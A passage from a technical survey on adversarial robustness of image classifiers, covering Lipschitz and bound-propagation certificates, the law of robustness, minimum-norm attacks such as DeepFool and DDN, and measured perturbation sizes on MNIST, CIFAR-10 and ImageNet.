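The simplest certificate divides the margin |f(x)| by L, the greatest length the gradient reaches in a ball around x, whereas the first-order estimate divides it by the gradient's length at x. A perturbation of length r inside the ball changes the output f by at most L·r, so it can't flip the prediction if L·r is below |f(x)|. The certified radius is |f(x)|/L or the radius of the ball, whichever is smaller.

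With several classes, L usually bounds how fast the vector of scores can change with the input, and the certified radius is M/(√2·L), where M is the gap between the top two scores. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a survey, points out that a large M doesn't indicate robustness unless L is also known. The formula can also give a radius smaller than necessary, because L counts changes that raise every score equally, which don't affect the prediction. Bounding the gradient of each score difference directly avoids this.

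A network with two inputs and two neurons is small enough to work through by hand:

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 − max(0, x₁) − 2·max(0, x₂ − 1).

At the input (1, 0) the output is 2. Only the first neuron is on, so the gradient has length 1 and the first-order estimate is 2.

To find the exact distance, we can take each combination of neurons being on or off, since the network is linear within each one. With only the first neuron on, f = 3 − x₁, which reaches zero at a distance of 2. With both on, f = 5 − x₁ − 2x₂, and the nearest zero is at (1.8, 1.6), a distance of 4/√5 or 1.79. With only the second on, the nearest zero is 2.69 away, and with both off the output is always 3. The minimal perturbation is therefore 1.79. It is shorter than the first-order estimate because the second neuron switches on along the way. Three standard methods give these certified radii:

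| Method | Radius |
|---|---|
| Product of layer norms | 0.89 |
| Local Lipschitz bound | 1.00 |
| Linear relaxation | 1.46 |
| Exact distance | 1.79 |

### Why the product of layer norms is loose

The norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. A ReLU never increases the distance between two vectors, so the product of the layers' norms is a valid L for the whole network. In the example the norms are 1 and √5, which gives a radius of 2/√5.

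One weakness is that this L has to hold everywhere, including at inputs that turn on neurons that are off near x. In the example, the gradient has length √5 where both neurons are on. The same problem affects the robust network that gives each of K perpendicular features its own neuron with a threshold. With K = 10,000, the product certifies a radius of only 0.005, although the network withstands any perturbation shorter than 0.5. The network's gradient reaches the length given by the product only where all the neurons are on at once, which requires inputs more than 50 times as long as the data.

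Multiplying the layer norms also assumes that every layer receives the vector it stretches most. A wide square layer with standard random weights has a norm of about 2.8, but a typical signal keeps about the same length after passing through the layer and its ReLU. Over ten such layers the product reaches about 33,000, while the gradient typically has a length of about 1.

*ECLipsE-Gen-Local* (Xu and Sivaranjani, 2025) reports a more extreme case, a random 30-layer network with five inputs for which the product was about 3 × 10¹⁰. At that value, the certified radius for a score gap of 1 is about 2 × 10⁻¹¹.

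### Local Lipschitz bounds

Avant and Morgansen reduce the first weakness by working within a ball of radius ε around one input. For each neuron in the first layer, they compute the largest value its input can take in the ball. If that value is negative, the neuron stays off, so they drop it. If the neuron starts off but could switch on, they replace its slope of 1 with the smaller average slope between its starting value and its largest value. Multiplying the norm of the reduced matrix by ε gives the radius of the ball for the next layer.

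In the example, the second neuron can't activate while ε is at most 1, so L = 1. For larger ε it can activate, which raises L to √5, and the certificate fails. The certified radius is therefore 1.

Avant and Morgansen applied the method to four clean-trained networks, including the large image classifiers AlexNet and VGG-16, with one image for each. It raised the certified radius from 0.00051, the value from the product of norms, to 0.052 for MNIST, and from 0.00039 to 0.0042 for CIFAR-10. The method still multiplies one norm per layer, because it passes only a distance, not a direction, from each layer to the next. Max-pooling layers, which keep the largest value in each window, can also increase L. If the windows are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, a pixel can be the largest in four of them, and the layer doubles L.

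Semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation over matrices, can also account for how neurons in different layers interact, but the computation it needs grows quickly with the size of the network. Xu and Sivaranjani split the problem into one small program per layer and use local information about the slopes each neuron can have. On a random 30-layer network, their bound came close to the length of the gradient at the centre once the ball's radius was about 1/25. That length is a lower limit on L, so the bound was nearly as tight as possible at that radius.

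### Relaxation and exact search

Bound propagation keeps information about direction that multiplying the layers' norms discards. It replaces each neuron that could be on or off with linear upper and lower bounds. If the neuron's input z lies between l < 0 and u > 0, the upper bound is the line (z − l)·u/(u − l), which meets the ReLU at both ends. *Privacy-Preserving Robustness Verification for Neural Networks* (2026) describes CROWN, a widely used method in which the lower bound has the same slope and passes through zero. Substituting these bounds through the network gives a linear lower bound on the margin that holds throughout the ball.

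For the example with ε = 1.46, the result is f ≥ 2.15 − 0.84·x₁ − 0.32·x₂, and the right-hand side just reaches zero at the edge of the ball. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that a positive margin for the relaxed network certifies the real one, because the relaxed network's possible outputs include all of the real network's outputs. The real network may still be robust when the relaxed network's margin isn't positive.

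Exact verification of ReLU networks is NP-hard. Verifiers that aim for exact answers use branch and bound, which *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) describes. The verifier splits an undecided neuron into an "on" case and an "off" case, bounds the margin in each, and splits again wherever the bound is inconclusive. Splitting every undecided neuron would be the same as the search over regions done by hand above. With 50 undecided neurons there could be about 10¹⁵ cases, so verifiers need good bounds to rule out most of them early.

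Those bounds are poor for l2 perturbations, for a reason that Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, identify. Bound propagation builds its linear bounds for a box that contains the ball. In n dimensions, the corners of the box are √n times as far from the centre as the surface of the ball. For a CIFAR-10 image and a ball of radius 0.031, the corners are about 1.7 away. Chiu and colleagues derive bounds for the ball itself, at the cost of one extra parameter per layer. They tested these on 200 CIFAR-10 images at that radius, with a network of about 65,000 neurons:

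| Method | Images certified |
|---|---|
| Bound propagation alone | 2.5% |
| Bound propagation with splitting and extra constraints | 6% |
| Product of layer norms | 47.5% |
| SDP-CROWN | 63.5% |
| Upper limit from attacks | 72.5% |

SDP-CROWN took 73 seconds per image. For a small MNIST network and a radius of 1, a full semidefinite relaxation certified 53% of images, close to the upper limit of 54% from attacks, but took about 18 minutes per image.

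Chiu and colleagues retrained every network to have a small Lipschitz bound, so that the certificates would be large enough to compare. Their figures therefore don't describe ordinary clean-trained networks, and the retraining also explains why the product of norms did so well. Much of the recent progress in certification concerns networks trained to be certifiable, so the figures from Avant and Morgansen remain a better guide to certificates after standard training, even though they cover only one image per network.

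### A certificate for sparse features

Sulam, Muthukumar and Arora (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding*, give a certificate for a classifier that first looks for sparse features in the input. Let D be a matrix whose K columns are dictionary vectors of length 1. The encoder chooses the coefficients z that minimise

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ·Σ|z_i|,

and a linear classifier then acts on z. The dictionary vectors may overlap, and there may be more of them than dimensions.

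Let r = x − Dz be the part of the input that the features leave unexplained. At the solution, |D_i·r| equals the penalty λ for every active feature and is at most λ for every inactive one. The difference λ − |D_i·r| measures how far an inactive feature is from switching on. The encoder gap τ is the smallest difference left after excluding the s features with the smallest differences.

A perturbation shorter than τ/2 leaves all of those other features off. The reconstruction Dz never moves further than the input does. Since at most s features are involved, z itself moves by at most the perturbation's length divided by √(1 − η). Here η measures how much D distorts the lengths of combinations of s features, and it is zero if the features are perpendicular. If ρ is the gap between the top two scores and c is the largest distance between two classes' weight vectors, the certified radius is

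min{ τ/2, ρ·√(1 − η)/c }.

The gap can't exceed λ, so the radius can't exceed λ/2. A larger λ raises this limit but makes the encoder ignore weak features.

In one example, noiseless sparse coding data has K = 10,000 perpendicular features, of which s = 16 are present with coefficients of ±0.25, and the classifier weighs all the features equally. With λ = 0.125, the gap is 0.125 and the first term is 0.0625. The encoder shrinks the coefficients to ±0.125, so their signed sum is typically about 0.5. The weight vector has length 100, which makes the second term only 0.005. That length is larger than necessary, because a perturbation below τ/2 can change only 16 coefficients, and the weights on those form a vector of length 4. Using 4 instead raises the second term to 0.125, so the certified radius is 0.0625. In general, this choice of λ gives a radius of 1/(4√s), the same order as the radius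 that Allen-Zhu and Li's thresholds protect.

Sulam and colleagues trained such a classifier on clean MNIST images with 256 dictionary vectors, adding a penalty that pushed the vectors towards being perpendicular. On 200 test images, they could certify a share comparable to that of randomised smoothing. Randomised smoothing certifies a different classifier from the trained one, which runs the original network on many copies of the input with Gaussian noise added and returns the class predicted most often.

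A smoothing certificate does not give a lower bound on the smallest perturbation that breaks the clean-trained network. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 per pixel, and the clean-trained network picks the right class for 99% of the noisy copies of an input. The smoothed classifier has a certified radius of 0.5·Φ⁻¹(0.99), about 1.16, at that input. The clean-trained network could still misclassify a point only 0.01 away, provided the noise rarely lands on such points.

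### The law of robustness

In some settings L itself is large, so better bounds cannot make it small. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved this in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* for networks that fit noisy data too closely. They assume that the network has p parameters, each bounded in size by a polynomial in the number of examples n and the dimension d, and that its output varies smoothly with these parameters. The inputs have length of order 1 and satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with Lipschitz constant L stays within a few multiples of L/√d of its average on nearly all inputs. The inputs may also come from a mixture of such distributions. The labels are noisy, so even the best possible prediction has mean squared error σ² > 0.

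If the training error is below σ² by at least ε, then with high probability the network's global Lipschitz constant is at least of order

(ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to logarithmic factors. The proof starts with one fixed function. To match random labels of ±1, it must be far from its average on many of the inputs. By isoperimetry, this has a probability of about exp(−d/L²) for one input and exp(−nd/L²) for all n. A class with p parameters contains about e^p distinguishable functions, up to logarithms in the exponent, so one of them can fit the data only if L² is at least about nd/p.

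A network with as many parameters as training examples must have a Lipschitz constant L of at least order √d. Keeping L constant takes about nd parameters, which is also enough, because a function with one smooth bump per training point can fit any labels. The law assumes a limit on the size of the parameters, and without it Bubeck and Sellke construct three-layer networks with huge weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) removes this assumption for two layers, but its bound is weaker by a logarithmic factor.

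The constants are weak. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) gives an explicit version with a leading factor of ε/512. With p = n and ε = ½, this bound exceeds 1 only when d is above about a million, even ignoring the logarithmic term. Peter did not try to optimise the constants.

When the outputs are close to ±1, the law limits any radius certified from the global Lipschitz constant L to at most order √(p/(nd)), or 1/√d when p = n. This doesn't prove that a perturbation of that size changes the prediction, because L is the steepest slope anywhere and the network may be much flatter near the data. For example, a function of one variable t that equals −1 below −0.01 and 1 above 0.01, with a straight line between them, has a Lipschitz constant of 100. The global certificate at t = 1 is therefore 0.01, but the true distance to the boundary is 1.

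von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, bound the distance to the decision boundary directly. They consider a finite set of classifiers whose number has logarithm p ≥ n, and assume that even the best of them misclassifies a certain share of new inputs. Under isoperimetry and some regularity conditions, any classifier whose training error is clearly below that share has an average distance to the boundary of at most order √(p/(nd)), provided this isn't smaller than about 1/√d. This does show that small perturbations exist. Like Bubeck and Sellke's law, however, it requires data that the networks can't predict perfectly. In the sparse coding and cluster models, the features determine the label and accurate robust networks exist, so neither result explains why clean training fails there.

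### Which breaking radii are tight

For clustered data, the parameter norm gives a lower bound on the perturbation needed to flip a prediction, and in one case this bound matches the breaking radius. The gradient of a two-layer ReLU network is the sum of v_j·w_j over the active neurons, so its length is at most Σ|v_j|·‖w_j‖ ≤ ½‖θ‖². If every training point has a margin of at least 1, no perturbation shorter than 2/‖θ‖² can flip the prediction on any of them.

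Suppose there are K exactly perpendicular clusters without noise, half with each label. The network with one neuron per label has ‖θ‖² = 2√2·√(K/d), and the global solution of the maximum-margin problem can't have a larger norm. The certified radius of the global solution is therefore at least √(d/(2K)), or 1/√(2K) times the input norm. Vardi and colleagues' theorem gives a breaking radius of the same order for this solution, so the certificate has the right order, but the constants are far apart, about 0.7 in the certificate and 51 in the breaking radius. Training may instead reach another KKT point with a larger norm, for which the certificate is weaker.

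A matching certificate also appears to exist for the networks that Li and colleagues analyse after finitely many training steps. Every neuron's weight vector is close to λ·Σ μ_j/d, where λ is now the common scale of the weights. If the remaining errors are negligible, the gradient has norm at most about λ·√(K/d) everywhere, and the output on a typical clean input has size about λ. The certified radius is then about √(d/K), the same order as the perturbations that Li and colleagues prove break these networks.

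For sparse coding data, however, Allen-Zhu and Li give a breaking radius of √d/s² but no lower bound. Their theorem would still be true if the networks broke at 1/√K, as the linear classifier that sums over all the features does. Sulam and colleagues have a certificate, but it is for a different encoder.

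## What measurements on trained networks show

Most of what researchers know about the size of minimal perturbations for clean-trained image classifiers comes from attacks, because certificates for these networks are too loose to show where they break. An attack searches for misclassified points near an input and returns the closest one it finds. The distance to that point is an upper bound on the size of the minimal perturbation for that input, since the search may have missed a closer point.

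*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes fixed-budget attacks, which search for any misclassified point within a set distance, from minimum-norm attacks, which search for the closest one. A fixed-budget attack can also estimate the minimal perturbation if it is run at several distances. Cinà and colleagues double the distance after a failure and halve it after a success until they have one of each, then bisect between the two distances. Papers usually report the median minimal perturbation over a test set, which estimates the radius at which the robust error reaches one half.

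### How the attacks search

*DeepFool* applies the first-order estimate repeatedly. For a network with a single score f, it moves from x to

x − f(x)·∇f(x)/‖∇f(x)‖²,

which is the nearest point where the linear approximation at x reaches zero. It then makes a new linear approximation there, and repeats this until the prediction changes. Each step is as short as its own approximation allows, but several steps in different directions can add up to a perturbation that is longer than necessary. The shortest perturbation meets a smooth boundary at a right angle, so *Revisiting DeepFool* adds a projection step that turns the total perturbation towards the gradient.

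Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) minimises the perturbation's length plus a penalty that applies while the network still gives the right answer. If the penalty has too little weight, the search ends without causing a misclassification, and if it has too much, the perturbation goes further past the decision boundary than necessary. Rony, Granger and colleagues (2020) note in *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* that the best weight varies by orders of magnitude between images and between networks, so C&W needs many runs. Their attack, ALMA, instead adjusts the weight at every step.

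DDN ("decoupled direction and norm") sets the perturbation's norm directly instead of using a penalty. According to the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), each iteration adds a gradient step of fixed length to the perturbation, then rescales the result to a chosen norm. That norm shrinks slightly if the current point is misclassified and grows slightly if it isn't. The gradient therefore affects only the perturbation's direction. *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2018) reports that DDN came within 5% of C&W's l2 norm on MNIST in 100 iterations, while C&W used 54,007.

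FMN, the "fast minimum-norm" attack, extends the same idea to other norms. *HO-FMN* (2024) describes it as alternating between two steps. One reduces the permitted distance while the current point is misclassified, and the other moves the perturbation towards an error within that distance. *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints* (2021) reports that FMN only matches other attacks for l2 perturbations.

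All five attacks follow gradients, and they can miss a closer error that the gradient doesn't reveal. An example is the two-neuron network from the discussion of certificates,

f(x₁, x₂) = 3 − max(0, x₁) − 2·max(0, x₂ − 1),

whose minimal perturbation at (1, 0) has length 1.79. The second neuron is off there, so the gradient points along x₁. DeepFool reaches the boundary at (3, 0), a distance of 2, which is 12% too far. Further iterations of any of these attacks from the same start wouldn't help, because the gradient never involves x₂ anywhere along that line. A random start that switches the second neuron on could find the shorter route. Scionis and colleagues use such restarts, and they also aim each attack at up to nine different wrong classes. They then keep the shortest perturbation that any run finds for each image.

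### How far the attacks fall short

Nobody knows the true minimum perturbation for a large network, so Cinà and colleagues compare each attack with the shortest perturbation that any attack they tested found for the same image. They ran 102 implementations of 20 attacks, with at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image.

Their score, called optimality, is 100% for an attack that always matches the best known distance. It isn't a ratio of distances, however. Let b be the average of the best known distances over the correctly classified images, and let M be the largest of them. If an attack's average distance is a, counting any distance above M as M, its score is

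(M − a)/(M − b).

The table below gives scores for the clean-trained CIFAR-10 network, a WideResNet-28-10, using the best implementation of each attack. The last column converts the scores to average distances, using b = 0.10 and M = 0.40 as an example.

| Attack | Optimality | Average distance in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 98.9% | 0.103 |
| DDN | 98.0% | 0.106 |
| FMN | 97.6% | 0.107 |
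| C&W | 96.0% | 0.112 |
| DeepFool | 67.2% | 0.198 |

In this example, DeepFool's perturbations are about twice as long as necessary, while those of the other attacks are 3% to 12% too long. DeepFool's original implementation stops after about four forward passes per image, whereas the others use up to 1,000 to search for a shorter perturbation.

The choice of implementation can affect the score as much as the choice of attack. The best implementation of FMN scored 97.6% on this network, but the one in the Foolbox library scored 66.2%. Implementations of C&W scored between 65.3% and 96.0%. A few entries look wrong. One implementation has a score of 66.2% even though it fooled the network on only 5.2% of images, which would put its score near zero under the definition.

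Attacks do worse on some defended networks. On one whose defence obscures its gradients, DeepFool scored about 1%, while APGD, a fixed-budget attack, scored 95.8%. This fits the view that gradient masking is mainly a problem with defences.

Scionis and colleagues found that combining attacks brings quickly diminishing returns. With 12,000 passes per image, their l2 combination scored at least 98.4% on each of 13 networks that they hadn't used to choose it. But the scores only compare the combination with attacks in their own pool, so they would not drop if every attack missed a smaller adversarial perturbation. Certificates provide an independent check for networks retrained to have small Lipschitz bounds, and the certified sizes are fairly close to those the attacks find, but clean-trained networks of ordinary size have no comparable check.

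More iterations also help the attack most on large images. In targeted attacks, which must reach a chosen wrong class, increasing DDN's iterations from 100 to 1,000 reduced its average perturbation on CIFAR-10 by only 2%, from 0.293 to 0.287. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the reduction was 18%, from 1.03 to 0.84.

### The measured sizes

Recent benchmarks mostly test defended networks, such as the 30 that Scionis and colleagues tested in 2026. AttackBench includes one undefended network for each of its two datasets, but it ranks attacks instead of comparing median perturbation sizes. The most useful figures for clean-trained networks are therefore several years old. Pixel values in the table run from 0 to 1.

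| Dataset | Clean-trained network | Attack and year | l2 size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Convolutional, 0.7% error | Search by Gilmer and colleagues, 2018 | 1.3 (average) |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-28-10 | ALMA, Rony and colleagues, 2020 | about 0.09 (median) |
| CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer | Per-pixel attack, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026 | at most 0.43 (median) |
| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | APGD, Rony and colleagues, 2020 | probably below 0.34 (median) |

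The 2026 figure is an upper bound. It comes from an attack that fooled the network on more than half of the images but wasn't designed to minimise the l2 norm.

The ImageNet figure is also indirect. Rony and colleagues report 0.34 as the geometric mean of the medians for three ResNet-50 networks, one clean-trained and two adversarially trained. Adversarial training normally raises the median, so the clean-trained network's median should be lower. On CIFAR-10, the corresponding mean over one clean-trained and two adversarially trained networks is 0.38. If the clean-trained median there is 0.09, the geometric mean of the other two is about 0.78, nearly nine times as high. The same ratio on ImageNet would put the clean-trained median at about 0.08. This is a guess, since the ratio may differ between datasets, but it suggests that 0.34 is several times too high for a clean-trained network.

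For MNIST, the geometric mean l2 perturbation over four networks, three of them adversarially trained, is 1.61. Rony and colleagues show the whole search for one digit, on which the clean-trained network needed a perturbation of 1.71. Both figures are consistent with the 1.3 in the table.

To compare these figures with the theory, we need the l2 norm of a typical input. The usual means and standard deviations of the pixel values imply a norm of about 9.4 for an MNIST digit, 30 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 200 for a 224 × 224 ImageNet photograph.

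| Dataset | Input dimension d | Measured relative size | 1/√d |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.14 | 0.036 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.003 | 0.018 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | below 0.0017, perhaps 0.0004 | 0.0026 |

The measured perturbation size is about 4/√d for MNIST and about 1/(6√d) for CIFAR-10. For a wide random ReLU network, the median first-order estimate is 0.67/√d, which is 0.024 for MNIST and 0.012 for CIFAR-10. The MNIST network is therefore about six times as robust as a random one, and the CIFAR-10 network is about four times as fragile. Random starting weights alone are unlikely to explain the fragility of trained networks. They could account for some of it, but training must also have changed the gradient or the margin a great deal, and in different directions for the two datasets.

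Part of the difference comes from dividing the perturbation's size by the image's l2 norm. Much of a photograph's norm comes from its overall brightness, which has little to do with what the photograph shows. Subtracting each colour's average value reduces the norm of a typical CIFAR-10 image from 30 to about 14, which raises the relative size of the perturbation from 0.003 to 0.0065. The same subtraction barely changes the norm of a digit on a black background. After this correction, the CIFAR-10 network is still more fragile than a random one, but only by a factor of about two.

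Fawzi and colleagues measured an even smaller relative perturbation size for two clean-trained CIFAR-10 networks, about 0.02% compared with 0.3% here. Their figure is the 25th percentile across images rather than the median, which should make it lower, but probably not by a factor of 15. Since two measurements on one dataset can differ this much, the second digit of any of these figures should not be given much weight.

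A network could contradict a theorem only by withstanding perturbations larger than the proven breaking radius, and only if it met the theorem's assumptions and the constant were known. Of the three datasets, only MNIST has a measured perturbation size above 1/√d. This doesn't contradict the theorems, because their constants are either unspecified or well above four.

### Why three datasets don't give an exponent

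When relative size is plotted against d on logarithmic scales, the three datasets are far from lying on one line, as they would if relative size were proportional to a power of d. From MNIST to CIFAR-10, d grows 3.9-fold and the relative size falls about 46-fold, which gives an exponent of −2.8. From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet, d grows 49-fold, and the exponent is about −0.15 if the ImageNet median is 0.34 and about −0.5 if it is 0.08.

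The last value agrees with 1/√d but doesn't count as support for it, because it depends on the guess about the clean-trained ImageNet network and because nearly everything else changes along with d. Photographs are more complex than digits, for example. Shafahi and colleagues found CIFAR-10 networks far more fragile than MNIST networks even at nearly the same d, so dimension alone can't explain the steep fall between the two datasets.

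ImageNet also has 100 times as many classes, which could make the minimal perturbation smaller or larger. With 999 wrong classes instead of nine, one is more likely to score close to the correct class. But if networks average the features within each label, finer labels should make them more robust, as they do for clustered data.

The architecture changes too, but it may matter less. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) compared two ResNet designs on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training, and found that the training method affected the distance to the boundary much more than the architecture or the test accuracy did. But two related designs are a narrow sample, and neither resembles the small networks that researchers train on MNIST.

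Changing the resolution of one dataset removes most of these problems. In the most recent experiment of that kind, by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues (2026), the average exponent was about −0.42. The typical change per pixel was 0.1% to 1% of the full range, which is roughly 0.2% to 2% of an image's l2 norm. Over the resolutions they used, from 64 to 400 pixels per side, 1/√d falls from 0.9% to 0.14%. The measured sizes are therefore of the predicted order, although they are for fooling a network on 90% of images instead of half.

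### What to count as a feature

To test the 1/√K prediction, we need a value for K, but K isn't given for natural images, and the candidates differ widely. The simplest is the number of classes. Two others are the local intrinsic dimension that Haldar and colleagues estimated and the larger number of directions that Melamed and colleagues found to hold 95% of the variance. If the features are perpendicular, K can be at most the input dimension.

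| What K stands for | MNIST: K | MNIST: 1/√K | CIFAR-10: K | CIFAR-10: 1/√K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes | 10 | 0.32 | 10 | 0.32 |
| Local intrinsic dimension | 13 to 38 | 0.28 to 0.16 | 9 to 32 | 0.33 to 0.18 |
| Directions with 95% of the variance | 153 | 0.08 | 216 | 0.07 |
| Input dimension | 784 | 0.036 | 3,072 | 0.018 |
| Measured relative size | | 0.14 | | 0.003 |

For MNIST, the measured perturbation size corresponds to about 50 features, between the local dimension and the variance count. This is plausible, but the predictions range from 0.036 to 0.32, so almost any result would have matched one of them. For CIFAR-10, the measured size corresponds to about 110,000 features, which is 36 times the number of input dimensions and therefore too many for the features to be perpendicular.

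So a classifier that weighs perpendicular features equally doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 figure, at least when the perturbation is divided by the length of the whole image. If only a tenth of that length, about 3, comes from features relevant to the class, a perturbation of 0.09 is 3% of the relevant part, which corresponds to about 1,100 features. The tenth is made up, but K does depend as much on the share of the image that is relevant as on the perturbation. Unequal weights, leftover random weights or packed features could also make the network more fragile than the formula predicts.

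Dictionary learning represents each image as a combination of a few learned vectors. The experimenter chooses the size of the dictionary, which makes it unreliable for counting features even though it seems more direct. The 256 vectors that Sulam and colleagues used for MNIST give a predicted relative size of 0.06, and a dictionary ten times as large would give 0.02 for the same network and digits. A useful count would stop growing once the dictionary is large enough.

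Sparse autoencoders fitted to a network's hidden layers have the same problem and a second one. Their learned directions lie in activation space, where a change of length 1 doesn't correspond to a pixel change of length 1, so the number of directions can't go directly into a formula for input perturbations. Activation sparsity, the share of neurons that are on for a given image, is a possible stand-in for s. But doubling a layer's width usually doubles the number of active neurons, even though the image hasn't changed.

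The choice of s matters even more for sparse coding, because the breaking radius of Allen-Zhu and Li, √d/s², depends on its square. If s is the local intrinsic dimension of CIFAR-10, between 9 and 32, the formula gives a radius between 0.68 and 0.054. Even at the largest s their theorem allows, the radius is about 1/√d, six times the measured size for CIFAR-10. The theorem is consistent with the measurement as an upper bound, but doesn't predict it.

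The other sparse coding formula, 1/√s, gives the order of the radius within which thresholds protect a classifier. For s between 9 and 32, it is 0.18 to 0.33, about 60 to 110 times the size of the perturbation that breaks the CIFAR-10 network. If sparse coding describes photographs even roughly, there are classifiers much more robust than those clean training produces. This conclusion is less sensitive to the choice of s than the others, because s would have to be about 110,000 for 1/√s to be as small as that perturbation.

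### Are the perturbations dense?

In accounts where a network sums over its features, a minimal perturbation should have a small component along nearly every feature. The perturbation's spread over pixels is easier to check. For a linear classifier whose gradient is spread evenly over n pixel values and is zero elsewhere, the smallest l1 perturbation is √n times as long as the smallest l2 perturbation. The ratio of the two lengths is therefore a rough measure of spread.

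Rony and colleagues measured both norms on the same networks. The ratio between the smallest median perturbations that any of their attacks found is 4.4 for MNIST, 9.3 for CIFAR-10 and about 22 for ImageNet. These ratios correspond to about 20, 90 and 500 pixel values, or between 0.3% and 3% of the input. The gradient of a real network is uneven, so the l2 perturbations probably change many more pixels than this, with some of them accounting for most of the effect. The figures pool clean-trained and adversarially trained networks, and the linear calculation ignores the limits on pixel values.

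A perturbation that changes every pixel could still lie along a single feature, since one feature, such as an edge, can cover many pixels. Gorton and Lewis provide the closest evidence on features. They found that attacks on ResNet18 activated up to 2.8 times as many learned directions as clean images did. Even taken at face value, this is far from showing that perturbations have a small component along every feature. A better test would express minimal perturbations in terms of learned features and measure how evenly they spread across those features, compared with the s features of a clean image.

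### Many directions around each image

Paiton and colleagues measured how many different ways a network can be fooled from one image. They used 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten from each class, that the networks classified correctly. After finding a short perturbation for an image, they looked for the shortest one perpendicular to it, then the shortest one perpendicular to both, and so on up to 50. The distance to the decision boundary rose most over the first few directions, then slowly. For the clean-trained network, the perturbations became visible only beyond the 50th.

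A linear classifier can't behave like this. With ten classes, its prediction depends on nine differences between the right class's score and the others. Each difference has one gradient, and a perturbation perpendicular to all nine gradients doesn't change the prediction. Ignoring the limits on pixel values, the search would find at most nine directions, each leading to a different wrong class. Here it found 50, so it must have reached at least one wrong class six or more times.

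The networks in the theory are also too simple to account for this. The network with one neuron per label, which maximum-margin training favours for clusters, has only two weight vectors, so at most two perpendicular directions can affect it. Wide random ReLU networks are nearly linear over the distance that matters, and a narrow linear layer of m dimensions passes on at most m directions. These models may still explain the shortest perturbation, but a trained image classifier has dozens of others that are not much longer, and removing the network's sensitivity to one direction would leave the rest.

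Paiton and colleagues also tried 100 random directions within the space that each image's perturbations span, and found that the boundary usually stays close to the image between the axes. But they counted only directions that reach the boundary before a pixel value leaves its permitted range, which were as few as 40% for the clean-trained network. This biases the result, since the boundary is probably farther away in the directions they left out. The curvature supports the same conclusion as the count of directions, because the boundary bends both towards and away from the image at every point they examined. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter and more distant.

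### Do different images share a perturbation?

The theorems on clusters predict a universal perturbation at most a constant factor longer than the bound for a single input. Testing this on image classifiers requires comparing the length of a universal perturbation with that of each image's own minimal perturbation. The existence of universal perturbations is only weak evidence for the prediction, because a long enough vector changes most predictions of any network.

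Minimum-norm benchmarks compute a separate perturbation for every image, so they don't test whether networks sum over features or each image has its own nearby boundary. A direct test would find the shortest single vector that, when added to or subtracted from each image, flips the predictions for half of a test set, and divide its length by the median length of the minimal perturbations for individual images. If networks sum over features, this ratio should stay roughly constant as the number of features K grows. If each image has its own nearby boundary, the ratio should be large and probably rise with the variety of the images.

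The sets of directions that Paiton and colleagues found for each image could also be used to test whether different images share weak directions. For two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a 3,072-dimensional space, a unit vector from one has on average only 1.6% of its squared length in the other. A much larger overlap between the subspaces of different images would show that the network has shared weak directions, even if no single vector fools it on all of them. Comparing pairs of images from the same class with pairs from different classes would then show whether the sharing depends on the label, as it does in the theorems on clusters.
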